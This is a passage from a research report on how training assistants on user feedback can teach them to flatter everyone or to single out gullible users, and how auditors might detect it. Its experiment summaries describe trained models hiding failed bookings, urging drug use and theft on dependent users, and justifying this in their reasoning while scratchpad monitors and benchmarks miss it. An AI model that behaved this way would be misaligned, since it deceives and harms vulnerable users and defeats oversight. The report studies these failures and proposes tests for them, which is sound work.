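Field studies show that ranking by engagement can serve people things they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets among the latest ones (−0.18).

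Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger, but partly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A thumbs-up on an assistant's reply is more like these stated preferences than like a click, so using explicit approval instead of engagement may still reward assistants for telling people what they already think.

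Feeds can also change attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ranked participants' feeds on X for ten days. According to Northeastern University, increasing exposure to hostile partisan posts made participants feel 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and reducing it made them feel 2 points warmer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that using X's algorithm instead of a chronological feed for seven weeks made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Users also began following conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Bocconi University contrasts this with a 2020 study in which turning off Facebook's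 algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to showing a system learning from its own influence. In 2022 the video platform tried to get users to sleep by giving a small ranking boost, between 1 and 5 a.m., to clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted clip. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity content that the system had underestimated, and that it then served more of it. On this reading, the campaign changed the system's estimate of users' tastes rather than the tastes themselves, but the system still learned from it how to keep people up at night.

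These experiments measure the average effect of feeds on people, but they don't test whether a ranking system singles out suggestible individuals, or whether it learned to change preferences because doing so improved the metric it was trained on. Outsiders can rarely run such tests because, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their work on manipulation, doing so requires permission from companies that the results might embarrass.

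### What carries over to assistants

An assistant's reward usually covers one reply or one conversation, so it leaves out most of the gain from changing a user over weeks. Targeting can raise the reward immediately, since flattery wins the café owner's approval in the same reply. The simulations are therefore better evidence about whether assistants learn to tell users apart than about whether today's assistants tend to reshape them. That could change if companies reward assistants for continued use or choose between versions on that basis.

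Assistants also store what they know about users differently from recommenders. A recommender updates an embedding for each user, which the company can look up. An assistant uses the same weights for everyone and infers what a user is like from the conversation or saved memories. Feedback training can teach it general rules about which kinds of people like which framings, which it can then apply to someone new. It often has better evidence than clicks, because users may tell it things that a recommender would have to infer. An auditor must look for the assistant's estimate of a user in its activations or behaviour, because there is no table of user embeddings to inspect.

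Assistants and recommender systems differ even more in the range of actions they can take. Kasirzadeh and Evans could count right-wing articles, but an assistant can favour one side through emphasis, tone or the order of its facts. This gives it far more ways to influence someone, though training also has to search through far more options to find one that works.

Users can try to steer both recommender systems and assistants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that infers a user's type from what they engage with, and gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating its user. If the tempting option holds someone for ten minutes and the useful one for four, they must turn down the tempting one more than 60% of the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by offering the useful one. In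 the model, steering becomes much easier if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. An assistant's user can send a signal by asking for candour, though a model that has undergone a threshold shift may endorse the user anyway.

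## Experiments in which assistants learned to target susceptible users

The best evidence that feedback training can teach an assistant to target susceptible users comes from experiments in which language models play the users. Like the recommender simulations, these experiments show what training can produce under conditions that researchers chose. Later work builds on an experiment that Williams and colleagues published in November 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

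### Training on simulated thumbs

They built four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What wins a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, table or ticket, which always fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | To claim that the booking went through, or to talk the user out of it |
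| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. A second model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Real users only occasionally give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and language models imitated this poorly. Williams and colleagues therefore counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, so a round of 160 conversations gave ten examples of each.

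The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies with a good label more likely and replies with a bad label less likely. It doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where a user normally rates only the reply they got. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

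The model in training was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its safety training made it almost entirely harmless in these settings, apart from some of its action advice. When every user was gameable, it learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model told her this was borrowing, not stealing, and advised her on how to hide it.

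Some of these behaviors spread beyond the setting in which they were rewarded. A model trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings. Three of Google's Gemma-2 models became harmful too, so the result isn't specific to one model. The largest of them is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### Rare users with clear cues

Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of gameable and other users in therapy talk, since many real people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth. The chatbot's prompt included notes on the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits, much like those an assistant's memory might hold. The traits implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The rating model's instructions matched the type of user, so a gameable overspender wanted approval for spending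 more, while the other kind wanted the chatbot to advise against it.

The model learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. Their share made almost no difference to how often they got harmful replies. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. For a company with ten million rated conversations, 2% would be 200,000.

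A test on single prompts confirms that the model's advice depended on the user's traits. When a user who had never taken methamphetamine asked whether to start, the trained model advised against it. When the prompt included two more lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

### Fainter cues

Notes like these come close to labelling the users to target. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of cue, in populations where half the users were gameable. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before when it had no notes but the opening messages made the user's wish fairly clear. When the opening messages made gameable users hard to tell apart from the others, the model struggled in conversations with one exchange but had no trouble in those with two.

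In another version, the two groups had identical openings, so only a user's later messages could reveal their group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

In the last version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it takes longer to discover that harmful replies earn good ratings. Zhang and colleagues found no targeting when an arbitrary tag marked the type of user, but they trained only one such model, and its training took an unusual course.

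The version with identical openings is the most like a conversation with a new user, and its error rates are high. The assistant caught 75% of gameable users and misjudged 20% of the others, a ratio of 3.75. With the invented rewards from the earlier example of candour and flattery, targeting at that accuracy earns more reward than candour to everyone only if more than about 12% of users are gameable. At 2%, candour to everyone would earn more. Williams and colleagues also expect the two rates to change with the mix of users.

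These experiments tested rare gameable users only with clear cues, and faint cues only where gameable users were common. It is still unknown whether training would lead an assistant to target gameable users who are both rare and hard to recognise, which is probably the usual situation in a real service. When the user's wish stays hidden, training can produce a threshold shift rather than targeting, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

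### How the model justified its replies

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. They had trained the model without this step, and 10% of the users in training were gameable. When responding to gameable users, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

One simulated user was a restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, who was afraid of losing his job because of exhaustion. The notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The model reasoned that a small dose would help him keep his job, and that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. When the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model reasoned about the dangers of relapse and suggested exercise or meditation.

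The model kept justifying its recommendations even when the prompt made the justifications absurd. Williams and colleagues wrote notes stating that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies, sometimes on the grounds that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*. In a few cases, the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities.

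Reasoning that mentions a user's dependence suggests that the model acts on that cue. This evidence is limited, because the cue was in the prompt, the instructions pushed the model hard to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not match how it produced its reply. The traces are more useful as a warning that monitoring reasoning for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases, because the model nearly always wrote that it was helping.

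### Checks and remedies that failed

Standard benchmarks mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their trained models. Scores often barely changed even when all users in training had been gameable, and when only 2% of users in the therapy-talk training were gameable, scores were no different from the original model's. The benchmark prompts contain no sign that the user is gameable, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Replying to a comment on their post, they guessed that adding gameable users' character traits to the prompts would make the results much worse. A matched-user test applies the same idea to the ordinary requests an assistant receives.

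The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It lowered the sycophancy scores of models that remained harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Filtering the training data helped more, though not reliably. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the conversations selected for training and discarded those it flagged as harmful. They also tried giving the filter a longer list of principles, rating harm on a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. None of these was clearly best.

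The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, they removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. By the end of training in therapy talk, the filter was rejecting almost everything. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more indulgent replies still got better ratings, and the model seems to have extrapolated from that difference. Removing the worst examples is not enough if the ratings still favour the more harmful of the replies that remain.

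The filter often failed to recognise the harm in booking assistance and action advice. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one example from Carroll's *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, and the model told them that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. Users may never realise that the chatbot talked them out of a booking, though they eventually discover a false one. The filter missed such replies even though its instructions explained that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deception.

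### When larger models exploit users more

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half the users were gameable. In therapy talk, notes again described the user's character. In the other two settings, the only cue to whether a user was gameable was how they wrote. For example, one gameable user asked whether to start drinking to help a career in advertising, and played down a family history of addiction. Gameable users with political questions wrote as though their view were obviously right.

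The training method was GRPO, in which the model writes several replies (here, five) to the same prompt. Training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulated the users and supplied the scores.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured targeting by the gap in harmful exploitation between the two groups:

gap(t) = H_gameable(t) − H_other(t)

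Here H is the average score, from 1 to 10, that a separate model gave to the replies at training step *t*. The score measured how strongly a reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or, for political questions, how far it sided with the user's ideology. A model that encouraged everyone equally would have a gap of zero, however harmful it was. The researchers recorded the largest gap each model reached during training and compared it with the model's size and general capability. A rank correlation of +1 with size would mean that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 would mean that they always had smaller ones.

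| Rank correlation with the gap | Therapy talk | Action advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk and more in the action advice and political settings. The results for therapy talk and action advice hold when any one model is left out. The political result is fragile, since leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation between model size and targeting to 0.12.

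The reversal is surprising because therapy talk and action advice are so similar. To explain it, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. Adding notes that described gameable users as vulnerable had no reliable further effect. The correlation became nearly as negative as in therapy talk only when both groups of users also wrote in the same style.

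They suggest that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warning signs, such as a therapist's role or a stated vulnerability, but also detect a validation-seeking tone more readily and exploit it. If so, a model's greater skill at reading users can protect them in one setting and put them at risk in another. In that case, an auditor should test an assistant in the role it has in the product, since good behaviour as a therapist is weak evidence of how the same model will behave as a general adviser.

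The ratings may explain part of the reversal. Among gameable users, the harm score accounted for 65% of the variation in ratings for political questions, 29% for action advice and only 5% for therapy talk. In both advice settings, replies could also get better ratings if they included questions for the user. A capable model may therefore have learned to get good ratings in therapy talk without writing harmful replies. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the 5% may be low simply because the models wrote fewer harmful replies in that setting.

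### Why learning from a model's own replies gives some protection

GRPO can reinforce only replies that the model produces. If safety training has made a harmful reply so rare that the model writes one in a thousand attempts, a group of five replies will include one for about one prompt in 200. The groups for the other 199 prompts contain no harmful reply to reinforce.

The KTO procedure used by Williams and colleagues also trained on the model's own replies, but it selected the highest-rated replies across a large pool of users. At the same odds, 160 conversations have about a 15% chance of including a harmful reply. If the simulated user rates that reply highly enough, it becomes one of the round's ten positive examples. Training on replies from another source could supply harmful examples without the model having to produce them first.

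Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether this protection comes from safety training or from model size. They ran therapy talk on two 7-billion-parameter *base models*, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Both reached gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. This is good evidence that the protection comes from safety training, though it is from two models in one setting. They trained only with GRPO, so their claim that other methods lose the protection is an inference.

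The protection can also fail without warning. Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started therapy talk with no gap. The 4-billion model still had none halfway through training, but its gap then grew larger than those of the two smallest Qwen models. Across all eleven models, the gap before training did not reliably predict the gap after it. An existing sycophancy benchmark was a better predictor in action advice, where models that were less sycophantic before training exploited users less after it (−0.87). It was not a significant predictor in the other two settings, and most of the other safety benchmarks did not help.

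### A rule about cues or a model of the user

In both sets of experiments, the text the model read contained the sign of susceptibility, and the model's behaviour came to depend on that sign. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Under this report's broad definition, any internal state that registers the trigger counts as a susceptibility model, because the experimenters made the trigger predict the feedback. In the favourite-colour version, a representation of "likes red" would count.

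An auditor would still want to know what the model has learned. It may have learned a narrow rule that links certain descriptions to harmful replies, or it may have a general estimate of how easily a person can be swayed, which many different cues can raise or lower. A general estimate is more worrying because the model could use it to target people whose vulnerability shows in ways that training never covered.

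Some results suggest that the model learned more than a narrow rule. Each new user's traits were worded differently, and the model's behaviour carried over to topics absent from its training. When the openings were identical, it had to infer the user's type from the conversation. However, Claude wrote all the descriptions of gullible users from one set of instructions, so they may share features that a simple rule could use. The colour version also shows that training can produce targeting without any concept of susceptibility.

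Answering a question after his talk, Carroll speculated that the model may already have learned which traits make a user vulnerable. Neither group of researchers tested this or examined the models' activations. One behavioural test would be to train a model on users whose notes call them gullible, then check whether it also targets users who have no notes but write in a validation-seeking tone. If it did, that would be evidence that the model forms a more general estimate of users' susceptibility, and researchers could then look for that estimate inside the model.

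### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take the harmful course have a good experience. They argue that targeting requires only a small minority of real users to give gameable feedback, since 2% was enough in their experiments. They offer several reasons to expect such a minority: people like to have their views confirmed, they rate replies before the consequences arrive, they can't see everything a chatbot does, and some may reward harmful replies on purpose. Trials on real users would have been costly and, with subjects like addiction, ethically doubtful.

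The reply makes a good case that gameable users exist, but offers less support for the idea that an assistant could recognise them. In the simulations, every user described as dependent in their notes also wanted approval for the harmful behaviour. A real person may trust a chatbot completely and still be angry when it encourages them to gamble. An assistant gains less by targeting people with a visible trait when that trait is more weakly linked to the ratings they give.

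The simulated ratings are not very reliable. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model rate the same replies from the user's point of view, its rating came within one point of the original only 12% of the time, though the two models agreed moderately on which replies were better. Judgements of harm were much more reliable, with 82% agreement within one point.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. In the experiment, 530 people conversed with four language models without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in much the same order overall, but an individual's own earlier choices predicted that person's judgements far better than the simulation did. The simulated users were also more alike than the real people. Simulated users are therefore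 a more reliable guide to average approval than to the differences between people, on which targeting depends.

The same experiment offers some evidence about real incentives. Training on the participants' earlier preferences made models more sycophantic, but fitting a model to each person's own preferences pleased people only slightly more on average than training on everyone's preferences together. This average could hide a much larger effect in a small group. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found that people in three collections of real preference data chose validating replies only somewhat more often. The preference varied with the topic and the user's openness, and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

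Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful come from some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. They think such training could have caused the behaviour in one of these cases. To tell whether that chatbot was targeting vulnerable users, an investigator would need to know how it answered less vulnerable people.

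## What decides whether training targets some users or flatters everyone

How much the assistant can find out about each user seems to be the main factor in whether feedback training produces targeting or a threshold shift. The models that Williams and colleagues trained could identify gameable users from notes or messages, and targeted them even when they made up only 2% of the population. Zhang and colleagues hid users' wishes from their model, and it became more willing to endorse everybody. They also repeated the training with those wishes visible, so their experiment is the most direct test of the difference.

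### Changing only the mix of users

The experiment reuses a training environment from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at Tencent to make chatbots more empathetic. A language model plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, it updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100. Of the 500 simulated people in the original pool, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

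Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on pools in which 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of users wanted validation. They did ten training runs, keeping everything else the same. They then gave each model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models labelled the replies, and each matched human annotators at least 96% of the time on replies where the humans agreed with each other.

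The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in validation seekers' share of the pool, the endorsement rate rose by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by an average of 12.7 points, and by 11.1 points when the same posters added a request to be told directly if they were wrong. The request had little effect on the original model either, lowering its endorsements by less than four points.

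Two further checks support the conclusion that the user mix caused the rise. The effect remained when Zhang and colleagues compared models that had drifted equally far from the original model, a check they needed because models trained with more validation seekers drifted further. It also remained, though somewhat smaller, when they replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that was not shown the user's private goal. The conversation still included how pleased the user sounded, so the private goal probably still affected the reward. A Llama model trained with 50% validation seekers showed a similar rise of about 20 points. But one Llama run without any validation seekers rose by 6 points, so the mix may not explain all of the Llama result.

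### A lower bar or worse judgement

A model might endorse more at-fault people because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it recognises fault as well as before and endorses people anyway. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses. Then

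d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Discrimination*, d′, measures how differently the model treats the two groups. The *criterion*, c, measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone.

The original model endorsed 61% of posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. Since z(0.61) = 0.28 and z(0.34) = −0.41, its d′ is 0.69 and its c is 0.07. The table compares this model with two hypothetical models that both endorse 52% of at-fault posters.

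| | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower criterion, same discrimination | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| No discrimination | 52% | 52% | 0 | −0.05 |

The trained models resembled the second row. Based on one judge's labels, raising the share of validation seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. Based on the other judge's labels, c fell more and d′ did not clearly change. If the original model's c and d′ shifted by the first judge's amounts, it would endorse 79% of not-at-fault posters and just under 50% of at-fault ones.

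Other work also finds that the criterion is easier to move than sensitivity (d′). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested when 44 open models judge an action to be warranted. They could make a model readier to act by steering its activations, or by training it to imitate its own steered copy, without significantly changing how well it distinguished good actions from bad. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that changes intended to bias a model's answers reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons that could show a shift, and moved d′ in three. The order of the answer options also affected the criterion, so an auditor should compare two versions of an assistant only on identically worded prompts.

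### Why the bar moves for everyone

A simple model with invented numbers shows why validation seekers would lower the criterion and leave discrimination alone. Let P be the assistant's estimate of the probability that a user is in the right. Suppose that endorsing an ordinary user instead of criticising them changes the reward by P − 0.6, so that endorsement pays only if P is above 0.6. Endorsing a validation seeker adds 0.3 whatever P is. If a share *q* of users want validation and the assistant can't tell which, endorsement pays when

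(1 − q)(P − 0.6) + 0.3q > 0

The assistant should then endorse anyone whose P is above 0.6 if there are no validation seekers, above 0.5 if they make up a quarter of users, and above 0.3 if they make up half. It still gains from estimating P accurately, because ordinary users reward it for being right. Once validation seekers make up two-thirds of users in this example, the best policy is to endorse everybody, so estimating P no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues did not test shares above 50%.

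*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general theory. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model's input doesn't include users' incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less to everyone.

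How a reward model averages over hidden context depends on the form of the feedback. If people give numerical scores and the model learns to predict them, it learns the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people instead choose between pairs of replies, the standard method ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a reply to each alternative. Strong preferences affect Borda counts less than they affect average scores. In the earlier example of candour and flattery, gameable users prefer flattery twice as strongly as ordinary users prefer candour, so flattery has the higher average score once more than a third of users are gameable. If people choose between the two replies, every preference counts the same, and flattery wins only if most users are gameable.

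Zhang and colleagues trained the assistant directly on each simulated user's score, without a learned reward model. The averaging took place in the assistant, which had to find one way of replying that suited a mixed population. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conclude in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training initially increases agreement if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than other replies. They often found this reward gap, and it changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

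The training method probably added to the shift. The model seldom challenged the user, so training had few such replies to reinforce, even for users who would have welcomed them. During training, the model's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

### When the model knows what the user wants

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on the 24.6% pool with each user's goal stated in words, either in the instructions to the model or in the user's first message. These models mostly targeted users who wanted validation. They endorsed at least 96% of posters whose stated goal was validation, whether or not the posters were at fault. They endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 points according to one judge. These models would therefore have scored better than the original on a sycophancy test that used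 only people with other goals.

At-fault posters who asked for honesty still received about 3 points more endorsement than from the original model, so some of the effect extended to them. Information about the goal also didn't make the model's verdicts more accurate.

Most real users fall between these two conditions, because they neither announce that they want validation nor hide it completely. Williams and colleagues came closer to this situation in their experiment where both groups opened with identical messages. Their model targeted gameable users but also harmed some of the others, so the two outcomes can occur together.

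### Models that other groups have released

Zhang and colleagues also compared publicly released models trained for empathy with the models they were built from. Before generating any replies, they recorded a prediction that two of them, RLVER-GRPO and MINT-4B, would both endorse more at-fault posters who asked for honesty. RLVER-GRPO's endorsements rose by 3 to 6 points, but the prediction failed because MINT-4B's did not rise according to one judge and barely rose according to the other. MINT-4B was trained on an outside model's empathy scores rather than on the user's own reaction.

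Of the six released models with usable replies, five showed the increase under both judges. The largest increase, from 30% to 64%, was in Kardia-R1. None of the models endorsed only the people who asked for validation. These comparisons show that the pattern exists in models anyone can download, but they can't isolate the cause, because each model differs from its predecessor in its data, reward and training method.

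### Which reactions count, and whose

An auditor can look for the same conditions in a real assistant's training pipeline by checking which reaction earns the reward, who is in the user pool, what the assistant knows about each user, whether the reward model takes the user into account, and over what period it counts the reward.

The choice of which user reaction to train on matters because people react for many reasons. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta AI put a heart on about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. When Meta trained most heavily on predicted hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. An assistant trained on such a reward can score higher by being warmer to everyone, without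 identifying who is susceptible.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the explicit goal. The team tried models that predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but judged them too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but not after a useful clarifying question. The team therefore relied mainly on trained annotators and used the predicted reactions only to help choose among candidate replies for the training data.

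Training on reactions depends on the mix of users who react. If 2% of users are gameable and they press the heart ten times as often as others, they supply 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or 17%, of the hearts. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in uses such as bonding with the AI and personal writing, and that training on them raised the rate of hearts most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who use an assistant for companionship aren't necessarily gameable, but an auditor should ask who gave the ratings as well as who the users are. Zhang and colleagues want developers to report the user mix as they would report a reward function.

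### What the assistant and the reward model know about the user

Targeting requires a reward that depends on who the user is and an assistant that can recognise the difference:

| | Assistant has good cues about the user | Assistant has poor cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the user | Targeting can pay | One policy for everyone, set by the average user |
| Reward model ignores the user | One policy for everyone, set by the reward model's average | The same |

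Real ratings always depend on the user. A learned reward model may remove that dependence by pooling everyone's feedback, or preserve it by taking the conversation as input. OpenAI's GPT-4o update rewarded thumbs-up clicks and changed how the model used memory, which are two of the ingredients of targeting. But OpenAI did not say whether the reward model could access users' memories or earlier messages. So many people noticed the flattery that it can't have been confined to a rare group, which suggests a threshold shift, though targeting could also have occurred.

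A reward model that reads the conversation doesn't necessarily reward targeting. Nie and colleagues found that their predictors paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had sounded before the reply. That alone teaches an assistant little about whom to flatter when training compares several replies to the same message, because a cheerful user raises the score of all of them equally. What matters is whether the advantage of flattery changes from one user to another. An auditor with access to the reward model can measure this directly:

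[r(x₁, flattery) − r(x₁, candour)] − [r(x₂, flattery) − r(x₂, candour)]

Here r is the reward model's score, and x₁ and x₂ are conversations with two users who ask for the same thing. Suppose flattery scores 0.2 above candour after the messages from the man who wants to open a café, and 0.1 below it after the woman's. The result is 0.3, so the reward model rewards the assistant for treating the two users differently. If the result is close to zero over many such pairs, the reward model gives the assistant little incentive to target users based on those cues.

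Some researchers are deliberately building reward models that depend on the user. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train one model to write a short summary *z* of each user and another to predict that user's choices from it. The probability that the user prefers reply A to reply B is

σ( r(A | z) − r(B | z) )

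where σ turns any number into a probability. This predicted choices 11% to 77% more accurately than a single reward model for everyone, in tests where groups of users wanted different things. It also avoids the Pell Grant problem, since the summary can mention that a student needs financial aid. But a summary could equally mention that someone responds well to praise, and the reward model would learn to use it. At least an auditor can read the summaries, which is harder with a user model buried in activations.

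*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on engagement records from a short-video platform to predict how a particular person would react to an item. A second model then proposes several items for the same person and learns from the predicted reactions. The paper uses this method only to choose items to recommend, but if a developer applied it to replies with different framings, the simulator would estimate g(u) for each user, and the assistant would train on the result.

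### How far ahead the reward looks

OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret flattery, but it won't help with those who keep returning for it.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studies Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The researchers trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' later behaviour, from their next message to whether they would return days later. They then used different combinations of these predictions to select replies in simulated conversations. Selecting for return visits alone worked poorly, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes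 back next week. Selecting for a mixture of 26 signals raised predicted retention about twice as much as selecting for return visits alone. Selecting only for replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less distress.

Those percentages come from a predictor that Zhu and colleagues trust to rank rewards but not to measure their effects precisely. Even so, the ranking gives reason to worry that pleasing people can be an effective way to pursue a long-term goal. The company gave real users a model trained on the mixture, which also rewarded signs of therapeutic progress. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users per group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users expressed more agreement and more insight into their problems. Zhu and colleagues did not try the agreement-only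 reward on real people, because they considered it a safety risk.

As with recommenders, a company can also reward approval when it chooses which version to release. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the users' response. User approval had also been used as a reward in training the update.

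## Testing behaviour with matched users

A *matched-user test* gives an assistant the same request from users who differ only in cues that suggest how easily they are swayed, then compares the replies. Outsiders can run it because it doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. It can also reveal mistreatment of a small group, which users' average reactions can hide in a trial like OpenAI's for the GPT-4o update.

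### Why averages miss targeting

Suppose an assistant gives harmful replies to 5% of ordinary users and 45% of gameable ones, who make up 2% of its users. The overall rate of harmful replies is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 45% = 5.8%

In 1,000 random conversations, an auditor should expect about 58 harmful replies, compared with 50 if the assistant treated everyone as an ordinary user. The standard error is about 7, so the excess of 8 is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 6,000 conversations and would already have to know that the normal rate was 5%. Even then, she would not know which users were getting the extra harmful replies.

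Now suppose she writes 100 users of each kind. She should expect about 45 harmful replies to the gameable users and 5 to the others. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) = 0.054

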